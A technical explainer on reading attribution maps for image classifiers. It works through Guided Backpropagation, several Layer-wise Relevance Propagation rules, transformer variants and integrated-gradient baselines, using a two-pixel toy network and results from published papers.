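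A grey area in a guided map therefore isn't evidence that the network ignored that part of the image. The visible areas also need careful interpretation. When Joshi and Guerzhoy's network misjudged the orientation of one photograph, the map showed the outline of a wine glass, and they suggested that the network had mistaken the glass for a light fixture. They call such interpretations "necessarily speculative". That seems right, because a map of mostly edges would probably outline the glass whether the network relied on its shape or on something else about it.

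### Networks without ReLUs

The rule depends on a neuron being either on or off, but many current networks replace the ReLU with smooth functions that don't have these two states. *DAVE* (2026), a paper on attribution for vision transformers, writes two common ones, GELU and Swish (also called SiLU), as the input multiplied by a smooth gate between 0 and 1. For an input of −1, a ReLU outputs 0, whereas GELU outputs about −0.16. *λ-GELU* (2026) notes that such functions rarely output exactly zero.

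*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) calls smooth activations the design norm in modern architectures. Of the networks it tests, ViT-Base and DeiT3, both vision transformers, use GELU, while EVA-02 and EfficientNet use SiLU. MobileNetV4 mixes ReLU stages with smooth attention blocks. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and relates them to each other through a mechanism called attention, which has no ReLU to stop negative signals either. Guided Backpropagation is not among the 13 attribution methods that Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared across convolutional networks and vision transformers in *Does Explainability Transfer?*

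Software will often produce a map for these networks anyway. Captum's code searches the network for ReLU layers and changes the backward pass only there. If it finds none, it returns the plain gradient under the name of Guided Backpropagation, and the user sees the same general warning about ReLUs as in any other run. The same can happen with a network that has ReLUs if the programmer called the ReLU as a function instead of defining it as a layer, which Captum's documentation warns about. For a two-pixel network written that way, Captum would return 1 and −3. MONAI, a library for medical imaging, finds the layers to replace by searching for "relu", so it is worth checking there too that the layers were replaced.

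Comparing the map with the plain gradient can reveal that Guided Backpropagation's ReLU rule failed to run. If the two arrays are identical in a deep network, the rule almost certainly never ran, and the map should be read as a gradient map.

If only part of a network uses ReLUs, Guided Backpropagation can produce true gradients for some inputs but not for others. *Towards Transparent AI Systems* (2016) applied it to models that answer questions about pictures. The part that processed the image had ReLUs, but the part that processed the question typically didn't, so only the values for the words were true gradients. A large value for a word therefore isn't directly comparable to a large value for a pixel.

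Extending the rule to GELU isn't straightforward, because GELU's slope is negative for some inputs. At an input of −1, the slope is about −0.08, so multiplying by it turns a signal of 1 from above into −0.08 and a signal of −1 into 0.08. Discarding negative signals before multiplying keeps the first signal, while discarding them afterwards keeps the second. The order makes no difference with a ReLU, because its slope is either 0 or 1. The caption of a Guided Backpropagation map for a GELU network should therefore include whether the program discarded negative signals before or after multiplying.

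*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) modifies the backward pass differently, with versions for ReLU, SiLU and GELU. For ReLU and GELU, it multiplies the signal by a gate that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the neuron's forward total increases, so a neuron whose total is just below zero still passes back part of the signal. The result isn't a true gradient either, but the gate lets negative signals through, so paths that lower the score still affect the map.

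## Reading an LRP map

For the clean two-pixel image, the basic version of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) gives the stroke pixel a relevance of 1 and the gap pixel a relevance of 3. A signed display would show both pixels as light, with the gap pixel lighter, although the gradient and Guided Backpropagation both gave the gap pixel a negative value. Relevances are shares of the score, so a positive relevance means that the pixel's value in this image supports the class. Other versions of LRP give these pixels 0.625 and 1.375, or 1.5 each, so it matters which version produced a map.

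### How LRP divides the score

Bach and colleagues define LRP by a set of constraints, which more than one formula can satisfy. The relevance of the output neuron is the score. Each neuron splits its relevance into messages to the neurons or pixels that feed it, and these messages must add up to the relevance it received. A neuron's relevance is the sum of the messages that reach it from the layer above. Every layer therefore has the same total relevance, a property called conservation.

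Conservation alone doesn't make a map meaningful. Bach and colleagues give a single-layer counterexample, a rule that divides the score in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. The shares add up to the score, but they all have its sign. In the four-pixel example from the Stanford lecture, the cat score was −96.8 and the first pixel contributed 11.2 in favour of "cat". This rule would give that pixel about −8.1.

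The basic rule keeps the signs. Let a_i be the output of neuron i (or the value of pixel i), w_ij its weight to neuron j in the next layer, z_j the total that enters neuron j, including the bias, and R_j the relevance of neuron j. The message from j back to i is:

R(i←j) = (a_i · w_ij / z_j) · R_j

An input that supplied half of a neuron's total therefore receives half of the neuron's relevance, R_j. If an input's contribution has the opposite sign to the total, the relevance it receives has the opposite sign to R_j. The bias also receives a share, which never reaches the pixels.

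### The two-pixel network

In the clean image, x1 = 1 and x2 = −1, which gives h1 = 2, h2 = 1 and a score of 3. The relevances follow in four steps:

1. The output neuron has a relevance of 3. Its total consists of 2 × 2 = 4 from h1 and 1 × (−1) = −1 from h2, so h1 gets 4 and h2 gets −1.
2. The total of 2 at h1 consists of 1 from x1 and (−1) × (−1) = 1 from x2. Its relevance of 4 splits into 2 for each pixel.
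3. The total of 1 at h2 consists of 1 from x1, −1 from x2 and 1 from the bias. Its relevance of −1 becomes −1 for x1, 1 for x2 and −1 for the bias.
4. Adding the messages gives 2 − 1 = 1 for x1 and 2 + 1 = 3 for x2.

The relevance of the pixels and the bias sums to 1 + 3 − 1 = 3, which is the score. The gap pixel receives positive relevance through h2 because h2 counts against the class and the pixel's darkness keeps h2 low.

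Software can treat the bias in other ways. Bach and colleagues allow the bias's share of the relevance to go back to the inputs. If the two pixels split the −1 equally, they get 0.5 and 2.5, which add up to 3, but the gap pixel has five times the relevance of the stroke pixel instead of three. Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, write the rule with no bias in the denominator. The two pixels contribute 1 and −1 at h2, so this formula would divide by zero there.

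### What the sign means

Bach and colleagues read positive relevance as evidence that the class is present and negative relevance as evidence against it. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Samek, Arras and colleagues) gives the example of a classifier for urban scenes, where buildings and cars would get positive relevance and trees or wild animals negative relevance. *Tutorial* (Montavon, 2016), a guide to programming LRP, explains an actual prediction, the "castle" score that the VGG-16 network gave a photograph. The outline of the castle is positive, while a traffic sign and a roof on the left are negative.

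On a scale from black through grey to white, a black pixel in an LRP map marks evidence against the class, whereas in a gradient map it means that darkening that pixel in the input image would raise the score.

A pixel's relevance can change sign when the image changes, even if its gradient stays the same. Brightening the gap pixel to 0.5 gives h1 = 0.5 and h2 = 2.5 and lowers the score to −1.5, so the image no longer counts as a "4". The basic rule now gives 1 to the stroke pixel, −1.5 to the gap pixel and −1 to the bias. The gap pixel was the strongest support for "4" and is now evidence against it, although its gradient is −3 in both images.

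A pixel's relevance can be near zero because positive and negative messages cancel. In the clean image, the stroke pixel's relevance of 1 is the sum of 2 from h1 and −1 from h2. If h2 had counted twice as heavily against the class, its message would have been −2, and the pixel would have looked irrelevant.

### The basic rule is gradient times input

Multiplying each pixel's gradient by its value gives 1 × 1 = 1 and (−3) × (−1) = 3, the same numbers as LRP. The two methods give the same result for any ReLU network when LRP uses its basic rule.

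Divide each neuron's relevance by its output and call the result c. At the score, c is 3/3 = 1. An active ReLU passes its total on unchanged, so its output equals z_j, and the message to neuron i becomes a_i · w_ij · c_j. Adding the messages and dividing by a_i gives:

c_i = sum over j of w_ij · c_j

The gradient travels backwards in the same way. An inactive neuron contributes nothing, so it gets no relevance and passes none on, just as it blocks the gradient. At the pixels, c is the gradient and the relevance is c times the pixel value. In the example, c is 4/2 = 2 at h1 and −1/1 = −1 at h2, which are the plain gradients at those neurons.

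Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues note that the equivalence casts doubt on LRP's usefulness. The criticism is fair for the basic rule, since anyone with the gradient and the image can make the same map by multiplying them. The map also has the same noise as gradients in deep networks. The other rules depart from the gradient, partly to reduce that noise.

### Rules that treat negative evidence differently

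The epsilon rule adds a constant ε to the size of the total z_j before dividing, which prevents very small totals from producing enormous relevances. It also shrinks every message, positive or negative, most of all where contributions are weak or cancel out. With ε = 1, messages keep 3/4 of their size at the output, 2/3 at h1 and 1/2 at h2. The stroke pixel gets 1 − 0.375 = 0.625 and the gap pixel 1 + 0.375 = 1.375. Some programs use an ε too small to affect the picture. In one layer of a digit network, however, Montavon sets ε to a tenth of the typical size of the totals, which filters out weak evidence.

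The gamma rule multiplies each positive weight by 1 + γ before dividing the relevance. Negative evidence stays in the map but gets a smaller share. With γ = 1 at the output of the two-pixel network, the contribution of h1 rises from 4 to 8 and that of h2 stays at −1, so h1 gets 24/7 and h2 gets −3/7. Continuing with the basic rule gives the two pixels about 1.29 and 2.14.

The alpha-beta rule separates positive from negative contributions, divides relevance within each group, and weights the two groups by α and β. With α = 1 and β = 0, only positive contributions count. The output then passes all its relevance, 3, to h1 and none to h2, and each pixel gets 1.5. The gamma rule approaches this result as γ grows.

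| Rule | Stroke pixel | Gap pixel | Bias | Absorbed by ε | Gap ÷ stroke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1 | 3 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 0.625 | 1.375 | −0.375 | 1.375 | 2.2 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 at the output, then basic | 1.29 | 2.14 | −0.43 | 0 | 1.67 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row adds up to 3, apart from rounding, so we can't use conservation to tell which one is right. Both the rule and the network affect whether the gap pixel receives three times as much relevance as the stroke pixel or the same amount.

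With α = 1 and β = 0, a map for a positive score contains no negative relevance, so readers cannot tell from the absence of black or blue areas whether the image held evidence against the class. In the example, h2 lowered the score by 1, but the map does not show this.

The problem is worse when the score is negative. For the image with the gap pixel at 0.5, the score is −1.5. Only h1 contributes positively to it, so h1 gets all −1.5. Within h1, only the stroke pixel contributes positively, so the map gives −1.5 to the stroke pixel, which supports the class, and 0 to the gap pixel, which counts against it. Under this rule, the usual reading of the signs works only when the score is positive.

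Raising α to 2 brings back negative evidence, but the formula requires every neuron to have contributions of both signs. In the clean image, h1 has only positive contributions. A program that drops the empty negative group would double the relevance at h1, and the pixels would get 3 and 9 even though the score is only 3.

The value of β in a caption is ambiguous. Bach and colleagues add the two groups and require α + β = 1, so a map with α = 2 has β = −1. Samek and colleagues subtract the negative group and require α − β = 1, so the same map has β = 1. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues also subtract it, and write α as 1 + β. Only β = 0 means the same in all three papers. Under Bach and colleagues' convention, β = 1 would mean α = 0, a map built only from opposing contributions. Even with α = β = 1/2, which their paper uses as an illustration, h2 gets a relevance of +1.5, although it lowers the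 score.

### Different rules in different layers

Programmers often combine several rules in one map. Samek and colleagues use the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers near the output and the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0 in the convolutional layers below. For VGG-16, Montavon uses the basic rule in the top layers, the epsilon rule in the middle and the gamma rule with γ = 0.25 lower down, then finishes with a rule that accounts for the lowest and highest values a pixel can have.

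The result changes again if the two-pixel network uses the basic rule at the output and counts only positive contributions below it. The output still passes 4 to h1 and −1 to h2. The 4 splits equally between the two pixels, but the −1 splits equally between the stroke pixel and the bias, because the gap pixel's contribution to h2 is negative. The stroke pixel ends up with 1.5, the gap pixel with 2 and the bias with −0.5. A map can therefore contain negative relevance even if its lower layers use a positive-only rule, because those layers pass down negative values from the layers above.

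The two guides also differ on max-pooling layers. Samek and colleagues send all of a window's relevance to its largest value. Montavon treats the layer as if it took an average, so every value gets a share. For a window with values 5, 1, 1 and 1 and a relevance of 8, the first method gives 8, 0, 0 and 0, and the second gives 5, 1, 1 and 1. The second method's map will look more spread out, though the network is the same.

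"LRP" alone is too general for a caption because it covers several propagation rules. A usable caption names the rule and its settings for each group of layers, and explains how biases are treated.

### Which score the map explains

The backward pass usually starts from the highest class score. When the network is wrong, Samek and colleagues suggest that it may be useful to start from the correct class instead, to show what evidence the network detected for it. Montavon's code first sets the relevance of every other class to zero so that the map doesn't mix evidence for several classes. The castle photograph, for example, scored 11.0 for "castle", 9.5 for "church" and 9.4 for "monastery", and a tower could well support all three. Montavon's digit code also applies a ReLU to the final scores, so a class with a negative score would get an empty map.

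A map can also explain the difference between two scores. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models that had to choose between two forms of a verb. Positive relevance then means the word favours one form over the other.

Suppose the two-pixel network has a second class, "9", whose score is simply h2. The clean image scores 3 for "4" and 1 for "9". The basic rule gives:

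| Output explained | Stroke pixel | Gap pixel | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for "4" | 1 | 3 | −1 | 3 |
| Score for "9" | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| "4" minus "9" | 0 | 4 | −2 | 2 |

The stroke pixel supports both digits equally, so it disappears from the map of the difference. Readers can't conclude from its absence there that the network ignored the stroke, or from the first map that the stroke helped the network tell a 4 from a 9.

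### LRP on transformers

The attention layers of a vision transformer work on tokens, the lists of numbers that stand for patches of the image. Each layer computes how much weight each token gives to every other token, then uses these attention weights to average a set of numbers called values. Both the attention weights and the values depend on the image, so the basic rule, which applies to a fixed weight multiplied by a changing input, doesn't cover their product.

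*XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention and LayerNorm, a step that rescales each token to a standard spread, as the main causes of unreliable explanations. Its method, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights and the rescaling factor as constants, so all the relevance in an attention layer flows back through the values and none through the calculation of the attention weights.

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, instead give half of each product's relevance to the attention weight and half to the value. The first half then has to pass back through softmax, which here makes the attention weights add up to 1. If softmax has inputs x_i and outputs s_i, and each output has a relevance R_i, the relevance of input i is:

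x_i · (R_i − s_i · sum of all R)

Arras and colleagues point out that this step does not conserve relevance. If every x_i is 0, every result is 0, regardless of how much relevance arrived. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the missing relevance to a hidden bias, because softmax produces positive outputs even when all its inputs are 0. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses the AttnLRP rules for models that combine images and text, and still presents conservation as a central property of the method. A particular map may therefore not add up to the score, even if a paper says that LRP conserves relevance.

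LRP also differs from gradient times input at the smooth activation functions in transformers. LRP passes a neuron's relevance through such a function unchanged. For a GELU with an input of −1, this is equivalent to multiplying the backward signal by the output divided by the input, about 0.16, whereas the gradient would multiply it by about −0.08. The two methods can therefore disagree in sign as well as size.

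Achtibat and colleagues tested their maps on ViT-B-16, a standard vision transformer, by replacing patches of the image with a neutral value. The score is the gap between the damage from removing the most relevant patches first and the damage from removing the least relevant first, so higher is better. Gradient times input scored 0.80 and CP-LRP with the epsilon rule scored 2.53. Changing epsilon to gamma in the ordinary linear layers raised CP-LRP to 6.06, and AttnLRP with the same gamma rule reached 6.19. Nearly all of AttnLRP's improvement over CP-LRP with epsilon therefore came from the gamma rule rather than the new treatment of attention.

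*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that splitting products equally makes relevance depend on how the programmer wrote the calculation. For example, in 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, if the program multiplies 2 by 3 first, the rule gives the three numbers relevances of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. Yet setting any one of the numbers to zero would lower the result by 24. On text classifiers, CP-LRP matched the effect of removing one input at a time better than AttnLRP did, although AttnLRP does better on tests that insert or delete inputs step by step.

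Later methods extend these rules. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, showed that earlier versions lose the relevance of a token's position in the image, and added rules to recover it. Their final map sums only the positive parts, so it can't show evidence against the class. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to each operation the software recorded during the forward pass, so it doesn't need separate rules for each type of network.

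### When conservation fails silently

Many vision transformers shrink the image in stages by merging neighbouring patches, and AttnLRP has no rules for these steps. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, applied AttnLRP to five such networks, using the ordinary gradient wherever a rule was missing. They divided the total relevance at the input by the score, so that 1 means full conservation. They also recorded how often the pixel with the highest relevance fell on the labelled object.

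| Network | AttnLRP: total ÷ score | AttnLRP: top pixel on object | HiLRP: total ÷ score | HiLRP: top pixel on object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 98% | 0.77 | 96% |
| PVT-v2-b2 | 0.00 | 80% | 0.38 | 98% |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 84% | 0.13 | 96% |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 93% | 0.35 | 97% |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 89% | 0.16 | 96% |

The relevances summed to zero in four networks and to three times the score in Swin-B. The program gave no error message. The maps still looked sensible, because a map that sums to zero still has a strongest pixel, and that pixel was usually on the object.

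Nishankar and colleagues trace the zeros to normalization steps such as LayerNorm. Suppose a step divides the numbers 3 and 4 by their joint length, 5. The first becomes 0.6, and doubling both numbers would not change that result. Its gradient is 0.128 for the first number and −0.096 for the second. Multiplying these by the inputs gives 0.384 and −0.384, which sum to zero. If the program instead treats the length as a constant, the first number gets a relevance of 0.6 and the second gets 0, so the total is 0.6.

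HiLRP, the paper's proposed method, sorts every operation in a network into one of four types: fixed linear steps, products of two changing quantities, normalizations and gates, and steps that only rearrange numbers. Each type has one rule, so a new network needs no new rules as long as all its operations fit these types. The program also stops if it fails to apply the rule to a normalization step. This can easily happen because timm, a popular model library, defines its own variants of these steps, and changing the standard version doesn't change them.

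HiLRP goes back to the CP-LRP treatment of attention. In the paper's comparison, CP-LRP retained 82% of the relevance, while the AttnLRP softmax rule retained 29% but located objects better on a standard vision transformer. So a map that shows the object more clearly can explain the score less well.

The HiLRP paper proves conservation at the level of tokens, but the gamma rule in the first layers disturbs it between the tokens and the pixels. On four of the five networks, the pixels hold less than 40% of the score, so their values are hard to read as shares of the score. The top-pixel figures are also weak evidence, since most objects in the test images are large and central, and a fixed blob in the middle of the frame does very well on the same test.

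Comparing the sum of the map with the score takes one line of code and would have exposed all five failures. A sum far from the score is worth investigating, but it isn't always a fault. In the two-pixel network, the pixels add up to 4 and the score is 3, because the bias accounts for −1. Arras and colleagues suggest a cleaner test of the software by setting all the biases to zero and running LRP again. In the two-pixel network, h2 then falls to 0, the score becomes 4, and the basic rule gives each pixel 2.

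## Pixels that must be bright and pixels that must be dark

In the clean two-pixel image, the gap pixel has the lowest value in the Guided Backpropagation map (−2) and the highest in the basic LRP map (3). On a scale from black through grey to white, it is therefore the blackest pixel in the first map and the whitest in the second. Yet both values mean that the pixel's darkness in the input image supports "4".

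### Combining the map with the image

A reader has to know the pixel's current brightness to draw that conclusion from either number. The table shows the four combinations of brightness and gradient, each with an example from the two-pixel network. The first and last rows come from the clean image. In the second row, a smudge has brightened the gap pixel to 0.5. In the third, the stroke has faded to −0.5, which gives h1 = 0.5, h2 = 0 and a score of 1.

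| Pixel in the image | Gradient | Guided Backpropagation | Basic LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright (stroke, x1 = 1) | Positive | 2, white: it should be bright | 1, white: its brightness supports the class |
| Bright (smudged gap, x2 = 0.5) | Negative | −2, black: it should be dark | −1.5, black: its brightness counts against the class |
| Dark (faded stroke, x1 = −0.5) | Positive | 2, white: it should be bright | −1, black: its darkness counts against the class |
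| Dark (clean gap, x2 = −1) | Negative | −2, black: it should be dark | 3, white: its darkness supports the class |

Readers of a guided backpropagation map need the input image to see whether a gap is clean or smudged. They also need it when reading an LRP map, because strokes and gaps both get positive relevance when they match what the class requires, so the map alone doesn't show which is which.

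The table holds under three conditions. The guided value must have the same sign as the true gradient, the LRP map must use the basic rule, and dark pixels must have negative values and bright pixels positive ones. The last condition often fails because many programs code black as 0.

### Blank paper as evidence

Handwritten digits suit this subject because people can check the evidence against a class as easily as the evidence for it. Bach and colleagues give the digit 1 as an example. Its vertical bar supports "1", and so does the absence of the horizontal bar at the top that would make it a 7.

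The main digit maps come from networks with three hidden layers of 1,296 neurons. These networks were trained on digits shifted by up to four pixels in each direction, so that they had to learn shapes rather than positions. Each digit has two maps, one for its own class and one for a class it resembles.

| Image | Part of the image | Map for its own class | Map for the rival class |
|---|---|---|---|
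| 4 | Blank space at the open top | Positive for "4" | Negative for "9" |
| 3 | Blank space on the left | Positive for "3" | Negative for "8" |
| 3 | Middle horizontal stroke | Positive for "3" | Positive for "8" |

The blank area on the left of the 3, where the other class would have strokes, separates the two classes. The middle stroke supports both, so it does little to tell them apart.

The pattern was the same for several samples and for networks with two different kinds of neuron. However, a ReLU network that stopped training early, at about 97.0% accuracy, produced broader positive and negative areas than one trained a hundred times longer, which reached 99.2%. A wide patch of relevance around a gap may therefore come from short training and doesn't prove that the whole patch has to stay blank.

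These are case studies, and the maps are persuasive partly because they match how a person would describe a 3 and an 8. Changing the pixels gives better evidence. When Bach and colleagues filled in the blank pixels that had the highest relevance, the score for the true digit fell quickly.

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating the Visualization of What a Deep Neural Network Has Learned*, use the same digit to show what a map loses if it leaves out the blank areas. They compare three maps of a 3: a random map, a map that marks every pixel of the digit equally, and a relevance map that marks the horizontal bar and the missing stroke on the left. The map of the whole digit doesn't explain the decision, because the digit's pixels alone are not enough to tell a 3 from an 8 or a 9.

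### Ink, paper and the numbers behind them

Blank pixels could receive this much relevance partly because of the input encoding. Bach and colleagues set white paper to −1 and black ink to +1 "to favor the construction of evidence on both black and white pixels". Both values are equally far from zero, so under the basic rule a blank pixel can receive as much relevance as an inked one.

An earlier experiment in the same paper used a more common preparation, which subtracts the mean of the pixel values and divides by their standard deviation. Most pixels in a digit image are blank, so the mean is close to the blank value. Suppose a fifth of the pixels are ink, with ink at 1 and blank at 0. The mean is then 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.4, so blank pixels become −0.5 and inked pixels become 2. In every product, an inked pixel's value is now four times the size of a blank one's. Bach and colleagues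 note that only the black pixels give strong inputs under this scheme. In the two-pixel network, with the weights and biases adjusted to keep the same scores, this preparation would lower the gap pixel's relevance from 3 to 1.2 and raise the stroke pixel's from 1 to 1.6.

Digit studies also differ on whether ink is black or white. It is black for Bach and colleagues, while Smilkov and colleagues describe MNIST digits as always white. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, coded black as −0.5 and white as 1.5. So "this pixel must stay black" could refer to a stroke in one paper and a gap in another. For digits, "must stay blank" or "must have ink" is safer.

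Reversing the encoding changes the guided backpropagation map but not the basic LRP map. Suppose a programmer codes dark as +1 and bright as −1, and flips the signs of the first-layer weights so that the network gives the same scores. The gradient and the guided backpropagation value at every pixel then change sign. Basic LRP multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value, and because both change sign, the product stays the same.

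### Dark objects in photographs

In photographs, a pixel that must be dark can belong to the object itself rather than an empty area. Smilkov and colleagues describe a network that classifies a ball. The gradient on the ball is positive when the ball is white on a dark background and negative when it is dark on a bright background. In a signed gradient map, the dark ball appears black because its pixels should stay dark.

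A small formula shows what basic LRP does with this ball. Let b be the brightness of the ball and g the brightness of the background, with black at 0 and white at 1. Let the score be ReLU(b − g) + ReLU(g − b), which increases with the contrast between them, whichever is brighter. For a black ball on a white background, b = 0 and g = 1, so the score is 1 and the gradients are −1 for the ball and 1 for the background. Multiplying the gradients by the pixel values gives the ball 0 and the background 1, so the whole score goes to the background. For a white ball on a black background, the ball gets 1 and the background gets 0.

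Switching to the epsilon, gamma or alpha-beta rule doesn't help, because these rules also start by multiplying each pixel's value by a weight, and the dark ball's value is 0. Encoding black as −1 and white as 1 solves the problem. The score is then 2, and the ball and the background each get a relevance of 1, whichever of them is dark.

### Shifting the encoding

The two-pixel network shows the same problem without any change in what it computes. Add 1 to both pixel values, so that dark is 0 and bright is 2. To keep the outputs the same, h2 needs a new bias:

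h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = 2·h1 − h2

The clean image is now x1 = 2 and x2 = 0. This gives h1 = 2, h2 = 1 and a score of 3, as before. The weights are also the same, so the gradients are still 1 and −3, and the guided values are still 2 and −2. Basic LRP, however, gives the stroke pixel 1 × 2 = 2 and the gap pixel −3 × 0 = 0, and the remaining 1 goes to the bias. The gap pixel was the most relevant pixel before and now has no relevance, though brightening it would still lower the score by the same amount.

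A larger shift can reverse the sign. With dark at 1 and bright at 3, the stroke pixel gets 3 and the gap pixel gets −3, so the gap's darkness appears to count against "4". Few programmers would choose such an encoding, but the basic rule does not guard against it.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, ran this experiment on MNIST. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons on digits coded from 0 to 1. They then built a second network for digits coded from −1 to 0, which differed from the first only in its first-layer biases. If a neuron has weights w and bias b, and the inputs shift by m, the new bias is b − w·m. Both networks were 98.3% accurate and gave identical outputs for corresponding images.

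The maps from the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation were identical too. The maps from gradient times input, LRP, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline changed. The maps from integrated gradients with a black baseline did not, because Kindermans and colleagues defined black as the lowest pixel value in the data, which shifted with the images.

They then shifted each pixel by a different amount, in a chequered pattern, and the pattern appeared in the maps. This time the black baseline failed as well. With another shift, they tried to produce a map that showed a hand-drawn cat. Such a shift is simple to calculate for gradient times input. After a shift of m, a pixel with gradient g and original value x gets the number g·(x + m). Setting m = s/g − x makes this equal any chosen s, as long as g isn't zero.

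Kindermans and colleagues conclude that a reliable method should ignore shifts that the network ignores. That is reasonable, but their experiments shift the data without shifting the reference value. If the baseline for integrated gradients carried the same chequered pattern, the pattern would cancel out in the subtraction and the original map would return. Basic LRP doesn't allow this correction because its reference is fixed at zero.

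### A rule for pixels with a lowest and a highest value

Two years before that criticism, Montavon and colleagues had derived an LRP rule that removes the problem for the first layer. It uses the fact that a pixel can't be darker than black or brighter than white. Let l be the lowest value a pixel can have and h the highest. When a first-layer neuron j passes down its relevance, pixel i gets a share in proportion to:

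x_i · w_ij − l · w⁺_ij − h · w⁻_ij

Here w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and w⁻ is the weight if it is negative and 0 otherwise. For a positive weight, the expression equals w · (x − l), so the pixel receives relevance for being brighter than black. For a negative weight, it equals |w| · (h − x), so the pixel receives relevance for being darker than white. Adding a constant to all pixel values also adds it to l and h, so x − l and h − x stay the same.

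In the clean image, positive-only sharing at the output sends all the relevance, 3, to h1. With dark at −1 and bright at 1, the stroke pixel has a weight of 1 and is 2 above the lowest value. The gap pixel has a weight of −1 and is 2 below the highest value. They share the relevance equally, so each gets 1.5. With dark at 0 and bright at 2, both distances are still 2, so each pixel still gets 1.5.

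| Dark, bright | Guided Backpropagation (stroke, gap) | Basic LRP (stroke, gap) | Bounded-pixel rule with positive-only sharing above (stroke, gap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 1 | 2, −2 | 1, 3 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| 0, 2 | 2, −2 | 2, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| −2, 0 | 2, −2 | 0, 6 | 1.5, 1.5 |

The result is stable even without the positive-only step above. If the output uses the basic rule instead, h1 gets 4 and h2 gets −1. The bounded-pixel rule splits the 4 equally between the two pixels but assigns the whole −1 to the stroke pixel, because both weights into h2 are positive and the gap pixel is already as dark as it can be. The stroke pixel therefore gets 1 and the gap pixel gets 2 in all three encodings. This shows that the gap matters more than the stroke, which the equal split from the positive-only step does not show.

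Montavon and colleagues preferred maps without negative values, but acknowledged that such a map assumes nothing in the image contradicts the class. These maps show stroke and gap pixels in the same colour, though the input image shows which is which. A fully dark pixel receives no relevance through positive weights, so any relevance it has must come from neurons that are more active when the pixel is dark.

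They tested the rule on pairs of MNIST digits placed side by side. A network with one hidden layer had to output 100 if the pair contained a digit from 0 to 3 and 0 if it didn't. Digits from 4 to 9 served as distractors. Under the bounded-pixel rule, most of the relevance fell on the digit from 0 to 3, and the total relevance matched the network's output. A map of squared gradients also favoured that digit, but it put a considerable amount of relevance on the empty border of the image.

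Another rule from the same paper divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights and ignores the pixel values. It also gives the stroke and gap pixels 1.5 each in every encoding. But if a smudge raises the gap pixel to −0.5 and the score falls to 1.5, the squared-weight rule still splits the relevance equally, 0.75 each, while the bounded-pixel rule gives the stroke about 0.86 and the gap about 0.64. In the digit test, the squared-weight rule's maps were blurred and didn't line up well with the strokes. So a rule that is unaffected by the encoding doesn't necessarily produce informative maps.

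### Choosing what counts as "nothing there"

The bounded-pixel rule compares a pixel that should be bright with black, and one that should be dark with white. Integrated gradients leaves this choice to the user. It multiplies each pixel's distance from its baseline by the average gradient on the way from the baseline to the image. For the clean image, in the original encoding, three plain baselines give three different answers:

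| Baseline | Score of the baseline | Stroke pixel | Gap pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (−1, −1) | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Mid-grey (0, 0) | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| White (1, 1) | −3 | 0 | 6 |

In each row, the two attributions add up to the difference between the image's score, 3, and the baseline's score. A pixel that equals its baseline gets 0, so only the stroke can get a nonzero attribution with a black baseline, and only the gap can with a white one. The mid-grey baseline gives the same attributions as basic LRP, which also uses zero as its reference.

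Each of the three rows is useful for a different question. The black baseline shows why the image is a "4" rather than an empty page. The white baseline shows why it is a "4" rather than a "9", because with only two pixels, an all-white image has both the stroke and the closed top of a "9". The best baseline depends on which comparison the reader wants to make.

For photographs, Montavon and colleagues suggest a reference image that removes the object and leaves everything else unchanged. In their example, the reference blurs only the building in a picture, so the sky and trees match the reference and get no relevance. Finding such an image for every input is slow, which is one reason they developed rules that work layer by layer.

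A poorly chosen baseline can hide disease in a medical image. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) discusses manometry, which records pressure along the oesophagus. Low values can mean that the normal waves of muscle contraction are missing, and this absence is the disease. A baseline of zeros resembles the diseased area, so, as with a gap pixel, the difference between image and baseline vanishes where the attribution should be largest.

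Geiger and colleagues define a missing feature more strictly than usual. A baseline usually only has to give the classifier no evidence for the class, but they also require it to be a plausible medical image that resembles the patient's own. They therefore use two kinds of generative model to create artificial healthy versions of each image as baselines. They compare these with standard baselines by measuring the share of attribution that falls outside the area marked as diseased, where lower is better.

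| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 85% | 92% | 65% |
| All ones | 88% | 90% | 84% |
| Blurred copy of the image | 89% | 87% | 81% |
| Healthy version (autoencoder) | 72% | 88% | 61% |
| Healthy version (diffusion model) | 75% | 85% | 60% |

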